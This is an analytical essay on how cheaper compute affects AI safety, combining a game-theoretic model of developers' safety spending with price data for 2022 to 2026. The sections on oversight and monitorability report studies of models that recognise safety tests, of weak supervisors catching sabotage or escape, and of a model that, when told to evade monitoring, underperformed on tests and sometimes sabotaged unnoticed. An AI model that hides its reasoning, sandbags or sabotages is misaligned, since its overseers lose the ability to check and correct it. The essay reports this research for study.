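All the Pythia models learned from the same amount of text, so the compute used to build them rose roughly in proportion to their size. The compute needed for a round of safety training also rises roughly in proportion to size. Since larger models needed fewer rounds, their safety compute grew more slowly with size than the compute used to build them. This is the case where θ is below α/β, so cheaper compute would make these models more robust. Howe and colleagues don't make this rough calculation, and it covers only simple classification tasks and one defence.

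It also leaves out attackers, who can buy cheaper compute too. For every model size Howe and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. The attackers' advantage shrank as models got larger, and if that continued, defenders would eventually gain the advantage. A price cut therefore has two opposing effects on robustness, and the experiments don't show which is larger.

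### Supervising stronger systems

Besides making a system resist outside attackers, developers need to notice when the system itself does something they don't want. Noticing this could become harder if the system is more capable than whoever is checking it.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker AI would succeed in supervising a stronger one. They had models play four games and rated their general ability with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10 per cent when the weaker model had to spot sabotaged code, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape. The estimated rates were lower still when the systems being supervised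 were stronger.

If a developer kept the same supervisor while its systems improved, these results would mean a positive θ. But a developer can use better supervisors, and people can use AI to help them check AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people working with an unreliable chatbot did much better on difficult tasks than the people or the chatbot alone. θ probably depends on how quickly trustworthy supervisors improve compared with the systems they supervise, and neither experiment measures that.

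### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are less useful if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and concluded that the ability to recognize tests grows predictably with size. It left out the Qwen family because those models' results looked anomalous.

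Later work has found a much weaker pattern. The usual measure is AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly telling tests from real use. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the score fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as Gemma 2 models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and it went up and down across model sizes in the Qwen 2.5 family. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a gain of only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Training a model to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, so how developers train a model may matter more than its size. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

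This is weak evidence for a positive θ. The models are also far less capable than the leading systems, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Developers also look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that this was harder with GPT-6 Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its reasoning, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. Astra's system card describes the change in readability as "a substantial decrease",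 as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

This may be a result of Astra's design rather than its higher capability, although at first it looks like a high θ. Astra uses looped Transformers, which repeat some internal processing before they produce text, so more of the work never appears in the written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. If the design is the cause, developers could avoid the problem at a given level of capability by choosing another one, though it might be less efficient.

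Task difficulty may also matter. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that a small model's reasoning became harder to monitor as logic puzzles got harder. The paper suggests that a model may rely on hints without saying so when a problem is beyond its ability. A more capable model could then be harder to monitor in practice, even if it is easier to monitor on any given puzzle, because people would give it harder work.

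OpenAI's other results for Astra suggest the opposite. Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI had also put more effort into safety, with new training methods and monitoring of all tool use by outside customers, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". Because capability and safety effort both rose, the comparison between Astra and Sol can't give a value for θ.

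### Where capability helps

In some markets, such as self-driving cars, θ may be close to zero or negative because only safe products sell. More capable language models can also be better at understanding and following the rules their developers set. Howe and colleagues found that larger chat models in the Qwen2.5 family were better at refusing harmful requests under attack. The trend was clearer than in the sorting tasks, probably because these models had already had safety training. Chen and colleagues found that the methods their agents developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so developers didn't need a new method for each size, at least over that range.

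Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general capability, as Richard Ren and colleagues showed in 2024. More capable models may be safer, or the benchmarks may partly measure capability. For example, a model that knows more facts may do better on a test of truthfulness without being more honest. On jailbreak benchmarks, however, Zaremba and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues found that models built with more compute tended to be less robust.

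The second reading matters for θ because benchmark scores don't measure how much damage a failure would do. A model that gives harmful answers half as often could still be more dangerous if those answers are far more useful to an attacker.

### A safety tax that rises and then falls

The compute model treats θ as a constant, but it could change as systems become more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe will probably rise at first and later fall. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause one, because they would struggle to build up power or to run a leading AI lab in secret. Systems somewhat beyond human ability would be much more dangerous and need far more safety work. By the time systems are far beyond human ability, that work may have produced a good general theory of how to make AI safe, and perhaps designs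 that need little supervision.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks the middle period is when automation is most likely to speed up capability research far more than safety research, partly because capability is easier to measure. He isn't very confident in this account. The later fall in difficulty seems the least certain part, because a new kind of AI could make earlier safety methods useless.

The share of compute that developers must devote to safety to keep their systems equally safe grows when θ is above α/β and shrinks when θ is below α/β. If the safety tax means this share, cheaper compute reduces safety while the tax is rising and improves it once the tax is falling. This relationship is exact if developers increase safety and capability work equally, and approximate if they adjust the mix.

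Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a system has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster. Its developer then increases both safety and performance compute tenfold, three times. If θ is 0.5 during the first increase, the chance rises to 94 per cent. If θ is 2 during the second, it falls to 84 per cent, and if θ is 0 during the third, it returns to 94 per cent. Anyone who had seen only the first increase would have expected the second to make the system safer too.

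### Why current trends may not last

For jailbreaks and other failures that developers already know how to test for, the evidence leans towards θ being below α/β at today's capability levels. Extra compute usually helps, safety methods have become much cheaper, and larger models don't seem to need proportionally more safety training. For supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the evidence leans towards θ being above α/β, but it comes mostly from games and from tests in which researchers told a model to misbehave.

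A single θ can't describe both kinds of risk, and the balance between them can change. Suppose misuse carries an 8 per cent risk of disaster and loss of control carries 0.5 per cent, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the first risk and quadruples the second. The total risk falls from about 8.5 to 6 per cent after one increase, then rises to about 10 per cent after the next. Early measurements would mostly reflect misuse, so they would show cheaper compute making AI safer.

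The risks that grow fastest may also be the hardest to measure in advance. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Their agents can't work on such a failure until someone finds a way to test for it.

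## What compute prices did from 2022 to 2026, and where the compute went

Compute got much cheaper between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, the price of renting the main AI chips rose for most of the year, while the price of using a trained model kept falling.

### What a dollar buys in new chips

Epoch AI estimates the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter by dividing their combined computing speed by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, this figure rose about two and a half times between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), which doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. An older Epoch AI analysis of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for GPUs in general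 and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. The two analyses measure speed differently, so comparing them doesn't prove that progress has accelerated.

Nearly all of the recent gain came after mid-2024. Before that, performance per dollar grew by about 6 per cent a year, while buyers mostly ordered Nvidia's H100 chip, whose price hardly changed. That figure then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Individual chips have become more expensive. In 2025 dollars, a Blackwell GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at launch in 2016, but is about 200 times as fast.

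Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach, and counts the price of the chip but not the rest of the server. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, with no seller's margin. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 in these figures.

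### Rental prices fell, then rose

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent it from cloud companies, so better chips lower their costs only if rents fall too. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of hourly H100 rental prices. The composite index combines many kinds of offer and gives extra weight to the biggest cloud companies. The contract column shows the middle half of prices for customers who commit for longer, apparently a year.

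| Period | Composite index | Longer contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Contract prices fell by about 43 per cent in two years and then regained more than half of the loss in five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the rise at 40 per cent and attributes it to demand. Anthropic's sales had nearly tripled in a quarter, more people were using open models, and newly funded AI companies wanted chips. The same demand pushed up the price of memory chips. The composite index barely moved, perhaps because the largest cloud companies seldom change their list prices. From February to April 2026, SemiAnalysis listed short-term H100 rentals as sold out, so a customer without a contract might not have been able to rent one at any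 quoted price.

Rents kept rising until the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and October 2026 they rose 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. The figures come from the price tracker Ornn, via the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of the company's older chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia benefits if people believe its old chips hold their value, but the price trackers also show rents rising.

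Chip rental prices began to fall in November. An hour on a B300 had cost $4.55 a year earlier and $7.72 at the end of October, but the price then fell to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. New American export rules had left data centres in Asia with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. According to a Taiwanese summary of that article, NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an executive at one AI service provider said that multiyear rents for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, whereas Ornn's hourly B200 price fell by only 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November.

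It is too early to call this a new downward trend. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, citing TechCrunch, reports that several index providers described rents as fairly stable in early December. But the providers' data come mostly from smaller cloud companies, while the largest companies account for most of the demand. Even after the November fall, a B300 cost 58 per cent more than a year before.

The level of rental prices is also uncertain. In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). S&P Global Energy, which has launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, notes that prices vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract. The largest developers negotiate in private, so outsiders don't know the r that OpenAI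 or Anthropic pays.

### The price of a given capability

The cost of getting an answer of a given quality from an AI model has fallen much faster than the cost of chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell roughly five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. The paper attributes this to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces.

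If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, as in Epoch AI's hardware trend, algorithms and economic forces together account for the remaining yearly fall of roughly 3.4- to 6.7-fold in the price of running models. On these numbers, algorithms can't have improved faster than that, and they probably improved more slowly, because prices also fall when sellers accept thinner margins. The efficiency of training models may have changed at a different rate.

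In 2026 the price of using a model fell while rents rose. AI services charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Kress said token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer chips also produce more tokens per hour, so cheaper hardware may explain part of the fall.

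Which of these causes lowered prices matters a great deal for safety. A price war lowers the customer's bill but not the developer's cost of training or testing a model. Running models more efficiently acts more like a fall in r, because safety tests and automated safety research use tokens too.

### Spending grew faster than prices fell

According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. They spent 16 times as much, and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance, so they got about 40 times as much computing performance. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three quarters of that growth and lower prices for the rest.

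Measuring from early 2023 makes growth look larger because the boom had barely begun. Comparing whole years gives smaller increases. From 2023 to 2025, spending rose fivefold, performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold, and the amount of compute rose about twelvefold. Spending still accounts for about two thirds of the growth in compute.

The timing also suggests that lower prices didn't start the boom. Quarterly spending rose sevenfold between early 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, while performance per dollar improved by only about 6 per cent. Over the next six quarters, performance per dollar more than doubled and spending rose 2.2-fold. In 2026 rental prices went up, and buyers still spent more. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 110 per cent more than a year earlier.

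Spending rose 16-fold, whereas developers in the compute model spent slightly less money after a fourfold price cut when θ was 2. But the model holds the prize and the number of developers fixed, and in reality both have probably grown. In the model, total spending is roughly proportional to the prize. If a larger prize caused the whole 16-fold rise, compute became about 40 times cheaper relative to what a winner could gain, and better chips contributed only a factor of 2.5.

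On that reading, compute could keep getting cheaper in the model's sense, relative to the prize, even while rents rose. By spring 2026 H100 contracts cost about 40 per cent more than in the previous autumn, but Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion, so the price of an H100 hour had roughly halved relative to that revenue. Revenue is a crude stand-in for the prize, and one company's sales may exaggerate how much the prize grew for everyone. Even so, the higher rents of 2026 did not necessarily slow the race.

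### Who used the compute

Much of this hardware did not go to the leading developers, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably isn't used for frontier AI. It estimates that in December 2025 the five largest frontier developers had a combined capacity equal to about 6.1 million H100s: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide. Google DeepMind's, for example, is 1 to 2.5 million.

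Estimates of a lab's compute are uncertain partly because other companies also run the lab's models on their own chips, and it is unclear whether to count that capacity. The lab may be unable to move it to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that how these arrangements are counted could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 per cent.

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's split between research and serving customers doesn't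 separate safety research from capability research, so any figure for safety must come from another source.

### How much went to safety

OpenAI made its 2023 compute pledge to a new alignment team. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a figure that would settle the question.

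The most direct figure since then comes from Anthropic, which reported that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety during one week in July 2026. The company measured this itself and chose what to count as safety. That week may not have been typical, since a large training run or a big batch of safety tests could shift the share.

OpenAI's 20 per cent and Anthropic's 6 per cent have different bases. OpenAI promised a share of all its compute at a certain date, while Anthropic's figure is a share of its research compute alone. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, so safety probably took between 3 and 6 per cent of the company's total compute.

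Anthropic's smaller share may have amounted to more chips than the fifth OpenAI promised. If "secured" meant the chips OpenAI was running at the end of 2023, a fifth of them was equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. Between 3 and 6 per cent of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 36,000 to 71,000 H100s, not counting anything it added in 2026. The comparison is rough because it sets a broken, or at least doubtful, promise by OpenAI against a single week at Anthropic.

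Outside estimates of safety's share of AI research have had to rely on measures other than compute. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a language model read the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and judged how likely each was to be about safety. The DeepMind titles come from an index of papers and the others from company blogs, which makes the companies hard to compare. The paper opens with a warning that the link between this measure and what it is meant to estimate is doubtful. The measure is an even less reliable guide to compute, because a short essay counts as much as an experiment that used thousands of chips. Companies can also publish their safety work and keep their capability work secret.

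Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staff instead. She roughly estimated that investment in safety roles looks negligible next to the money going into more powerful systems. That may be right, but it compares spending on staff with a budget that goes largely to chips. Headcount will also become less informative as AI agents do more of the research.

None of this includes a figure for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. Even a complete set of shares would be a poor measure of how safe the systems are.

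### What it would take to isolate the effect of price

The fall in compute prices between 2023 and 2025 doesn't show that cheaper compute leads developers to neglect safety, even though the share of compute for safety seems to have stayed small. The chip market illustrates the problem. From early 2023 to late 2025, the price of a given amount of computing performance fell by about 61 per cent while purchases rose 40-fold. If the price fall alone had caused that growth, buyers would have purchased about 4 per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price. But in 2026 rents rose and purchases still grew. Prices reflect both strong demand, which raises them, and better chips, which lower them, so these figures can't isolate the effect of price on purchases.

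The effect of falling compute prices on safety work is even harder to isolate. The money at stake, the strength of competitors, the quality of safety methods and the capability of models all changed over the same period, and any of them could have changed how much safety work developers did. There is also almost no data to correlate. A disputed pledge from 2023 and data from one week in 2026 don't establish a trend, especially since they come from different companies and use different definitions of safety.

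A better test would need a price change unrelated to developers' own plans, and a record of safety compute before and after it. The export rules of November 2026 came fairly close to providing such a change, because they pushed Asian data centres to offer American buyers capacity meant for Chinese ones. But the B300 price fell by only 7 per cent, and growth in AI spending was slowing at about the same time, which could have lowered rents on its own. Large developers on long contracts may not have noticed the change, and none of them publishes weekly figures for its safety compute.

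Comparing developers with each other might work better. Anyone who needed to rent more chips in 2026 faced higher prices, while Google DeepMind could use chips its parent company owns. If safety work grew faster or slower at the renting companies than at DeepMind, that would be some evidence of how price affects safety effort. The comparison would need a safety figure from DeepMind. It would also be weaker than it looks, because Google rents chips to outside customers too, so when rents rose, it gave up more income on every chip it kept for DeepMind.

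## When one developer gets cheaper compute

When compute gets cheaper for everyone, each developer's chance of winning stays the same. A discount for only one developer changes the contest. That developer can build a more capable system for the same money, its rival has to decide how hard to compete, and both may change how much safety work they do. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies regularly offer different developers different prices, citing OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. They use their model to work out which developer, if any, should get a discount when the aim is to prevent a disaster.

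For a developer that pays a price r and has a winning chance q, the two equilibrium conditions with independent risks become

r · Xₛ = α · σ · (q + d) / (1 + s)

r · Xₚ = β · σ · [q(1 − q) − θ · (q + d) / (1 + s)].

The numerical examples below come from solving these conditions, not from the paper. Unless stated otherwise, they use the same invented values as before: α and β are 0.5, A is 10, B and d are 1, and the undiscounted price is 1.

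### Small discounts and enormous ones

Claim 2 of the paper states that if d is greater than 0, a low enough price for one developer alone can bring aggregate safety as close to 1 as desired. A smaller discount can do the opposite. With θ at 2, and a rival that always pays 1, the results are:

| Favoured developer's price | Its chance of winning | Aggregate safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.926 |
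| 0.5 | 57% | 0.922 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.920 |
| 0.03 | 76% | 0.926 |
| 0.01 | 81% | 0.933 |
| 0.0004 | 90% | 0.957 |

Aggregate safety falls until the favoured developer pays about a fifth of its rival's price, then starts to rise. It returns to its starting level only when the discount reaches about 97 per cent. It would reach 0.99 only if the favoured developer paid less than a millionth of what its rival pays.

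Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that a small advantage can be especially bad because developers that fall behind may give up safety to catch up. In this example, though, most of the initial harm comes from the developer with cheaper compute. When it pays half price, its chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 96.2 to 95.8 per cent, while its rival's hardly changes. The extra safety work the developer buys doesn't keep up with the extra performance, as with a general price cut when θ is high.

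An enormous discount works differently. The square bracket in the second condition has to be positive, so

1 + s > θ · (q + d) / [q(1 − q)].

When one developer is almost certain to win, q(1 − q) is close to zero for both developers, and the right side becomes very large. More performance barely improves the leader's chance of winning, so it is worth pursuing only if the system is extremely safe. The same is true of the developer that is far behind, as long as a disaster would still harm it. This is why d must be greater than 0. If d were 0, a developer with almost no chance of winning would have almost nothing to lose, and the inequality would only require 1 + s to be above roughly θ.

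When risks are independent, the claim also requires θ to be greater than 0, a condition Jensen and colleagues don't mention. If θ is 0, a developer can't make its system safer by limiting its performance. The rival then buys a modest amount of safety work however far behind it is, and aggregate safety levels off at about 0.75. This seems to be a flaw in the model rather than a real danger, because a company with hardly any AI capability would still be a serious threat in the model.

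Jensen and colleagues add a more important caveat, which is that the claim isn't strictly true if developers value performance for its own sake. In the model, a developer that is sure of winning has no reason to improve its system further. In practice, its customers would probably pay more for a better system.

The discount needed for a decisive lead also depends on how the model determines the winner. A developer that pays half as much as its rival for compute wins only 57 per cent of the time, because each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its performance. If the better system nearly always won, a smaller discount would probably be decisive. But the advice for anyone who can offer only a modest discount would be much the same, since it may not produce a decisive lead.

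### Helping the stronger or the weaker developer

Claim 3 covers two developers that differ in B, the performance they get from the same compute. In the paper's figure, one developer's B is twice the other's, and a developer with a discount pays half the normal price. The figure compares giving the discount to the more productive developer, the less productive one, both or neither.

If risks are independent and θ is low, a discount for the more productive developer is worse for aggregate safety than the same discount for its rival. If θ is high enough, the discount for the more productive developer is better. If only the winner can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where capability makes safety harder.

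However, the better of the two discounts may still be worse than no discount. The following example has independent risks, and B is 2 for one developer and 1 for the other:

| Who pays half price | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.581 | 0.812 | 0.947 |
| More productive developer | 0.616 | 0.821 | 0.945 |
| Less productive developer | 0.620 | 0.807 | 0.939 |
| Both | 0.658 | 0.812 | 0.936 |

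With θ at 0, any discount improves safety, and a discount for both developers improves it most. With θ at 1, helping only the more productive developer is best. With θ at 3, it is best to help nobody, as Jensen and colleagues also find at the high end of their figure. (As before, only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

Jensen and colleagues attribute the reversal to competitive pressure. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a discount for the stronger one widens the gap between them and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend much on safety. A wider gap eases the pressure on the stronger developer, which can shift spending from performance to safety. A discount for the weaker developer narrows the gap but leaves it with strong reasons to cut corners.

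Someone choosing one recipient without knowing θ should probably pick the more productive developer. In the table, choosing that developer over the other lowers aggregate safety by 0.004 at θ = 0, but raises it by 0.014 at θ = 1 and 0.006 at θ = 3. However, giving no discount is nearly as good at θ = 1 and slightly better at θ = 3, so this is a weak argument for subsidising anyone.

### Two kinds of cautious developer

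In the model, the effect of giving a compute discount to the developer that cares more about safety depends on what makes that developer careful.

Claim 4 covers the case where a developer is careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. Two developers have the same safety methods, and the true value of A is 10 for both. One knows this, while the other thinks A is higher and so overestimates how much its safety work will achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the overconfident developer overestimates A by enough, a compute discount for the cautious developer is better for safety than the same discount for its rival. If their beliefs are closer together, giving the discount to the overconfident developer can be better.

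Suppose the cautious developer's system is 95 per cent safe and its rival's is only 60 per cent safe. If each has an even chance of winning, aggregate safety is 77.5 per cent. A discount that raised the cautious developer's chance to 70 per cent would raise aggregate safety to 84.5 per cent, if neither system's safety changed. If the rival's system were 93 per cent safe, the same shift would add only 0.4 percentage points, and a small reduction in either developer's safety could cancel that gain.

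Claim 4 fails when risks are independent, probably because a reckless developer remains dangerous after it loses. In the example with systems that are 95 and 60 per cent safe, aggregate safety would be 57 per cent whichever developer won.

A developer might instead be careful because it would lose more in a disaster, which means it has a higher d. Jensen and colleagues treat this case in an appendix and find that it is often better to help the less cautious developer. In one of their examples, one developer's d is twice the other's, and a discount for the developer with the lower d is safer at every value of θ. If A is ten times as high and B half as high, a discount for the more cautious developer becomes the better choice once θ is high enough. They couldn't find a simple rule that covers all cases.

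For example, suppose θ is 1, risks are independent, and the cautious developer loses 2 in a disaster while its rival loses 1. Without a discount, aggregate safety is 0.853. If the cautious developer gets half-price compute, its rival becomes less likely to win. The rival cuts its safety compute by about 3 per cent and increases its performance compute by about 3 per cent. The cautious developer's system becomes slightly safer, but not enough to offset the rival's changes, so aggregate safety falls to 0.852.

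If the rival gets the discount instead, it has less need to cut corners on safety, and its system becomes safer. The cautious developer is now behind, but it reduces its performance work more than its safety work, so its system becomes slightly safer too. Aggregate safety rises to 0.858.

These differences are tiny, and with other numbers the order reverses. The example gives reason to doubt that helping a careful company necessarily improves safety, but it doesn't justify giving cheap chips to careless ones. It also assumes that both developers value winning. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety wouldn't behave this way.

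A real company that worries about AI may well think that safety is hard and that a disaster would do great harm, so the two results could support conflicting recommendations about the same company. A company's public statements also don't show how much safety it would give up if a rival moved ahead. Given the model's results, Jensen thinks that changing prices alone generally isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts tied to a developer's conduct would probably work much better.

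### Amazon's deal with Anthropic

In practice, cloud companies decide which developers get cheap compute, for their own reasons. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that such partnerships give developers discounted compute, to varying degrees, and require them to spend a large part of the cloud company's investment on that company's services.

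Amazon and Anthropic extended their partnership in April 2026. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, much of it using Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its chips offered high performance at "significantly lower cost for customers". Jassy's company sells the chips, and his claim is about Amazon's customers in general rather than Anthropic alone.

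By the time Anthropic filed to go public, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in it and committed up to $15 billion more, Hindustan Times reports. The filing put Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon at $110 billion through April 2036. Anthropic apparently has to pay the difference if it uses less than that, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

Only some of this resembles a lower price in the model. An investment gives a developer money in exchange for part of the company, but it doesn't make each extra unit of compute cheaper. Developers in the model can already buy as much compute as they think worthwhile, so an investment alone would change nothing. Real developers do run short of money, so an investment may matter more in practice than a modest discount.

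Once Anthropic owes Amazon the minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips, using one more chip, up to that minimum, costs it almost nothing extra. But according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. An hour of safety testing therefore means giving up whatever the company could have earned or learned by using the same chips for something else, so its effective price of compute may be well above what it pays Amazon.

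Developers can still get a lower price by committing to large purchases. When Anthropic needs more compute at short notice, it typically pays more per unit. A smaller developer that can't promise tens of billions of dollars years ahead may have to pay the higher price for most of its compute.

Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had similar deals. Amazon used the same structure with OpenAI two months earlier, investing $50 billion as part of a comparable $100 billion cloud commitment, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What OpenAI’s IPO Risk Disclosure Really Tells Us About Microsoft’s Position* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft Azure cloud services. PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at more than $1.15 trillion in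 April 2026. Tom's Hardware later added up the deals in Anthropic's filing and got roughly $800 billion. The two totals cover different dates and periods, and Anthropic's mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, so they don't show which company pays less for an hour of computing.

They do suggest that neither company has an advantage close to the one Claim 2 requires. When both leaders get large discounts from the same few suppliers, the effect on them is closer to that of a general price cut. Developers without a cloud partner don't get these discounts, and FTC staff warned that such partnerships might make cloud companies more likely to limit other developers' access to compute.

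Jensen and colleagues assume that whoever sets the prices wants to make AI safer. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, sells it compute, resells its models and builds competing ones, so it has a commercial interest in how capable and profitable Anthropic's models are. This interest needn't conflict with safety, since a disaster would presumably hurt Amazon's investment, but it gives Amazon no particular reason to choose the discount that maximises aggregate safety.

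The arrangement also leaves Anthropic dependent on companies that compete with it. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that suppliers might reduce its compute, charge more for it or stop supplying it. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate compute. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, another AI developer. Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027, so a lead that depended on deals like this one could disappear quickly.

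### Whether a dominant developer would be safer

According to Jensen's summary, monopolies are good for safety because a developer with an overwhelming advantage feels less pressure to improve performance and can spend more on safety. This is true in the model, but aggregate safety measures only the chance of avoiding a disaster, not what the winner might do with its power.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes competition between states, in which a state that controlled transformative AI might dominate others more than the winners of past arms races did. A company with the same technology could raise similar worries, especially if its government depended on it. In the example with θ at 2, cutting one developer's price to 0.0004 raises aggregate safety from 0.926 to 0.957. A 4 per cent chance that the developer's dominance would lead to an abuse of power as bad as the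 disaster would be enough to cancel that gain.

The fear of being dominated can also make the race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies a key issue as whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. It argues that this worry could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a losing developer gets nothing but isn't harmed by its rival's success. If losing meant submitting to the winner, the difference between winning and losing would be larger, and so would the reward for taking risks.

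Defenders of a large lead can reply that an even contest is dangerous too, and that only a developer well ahead can slow down without losing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives this argument some theoretical support. It models two firms that can develop at any speed from a complete pause to a full race, while safety advances at a steady rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster once the more capable one is ahead of safety. In the paper's "pacing strategy", a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

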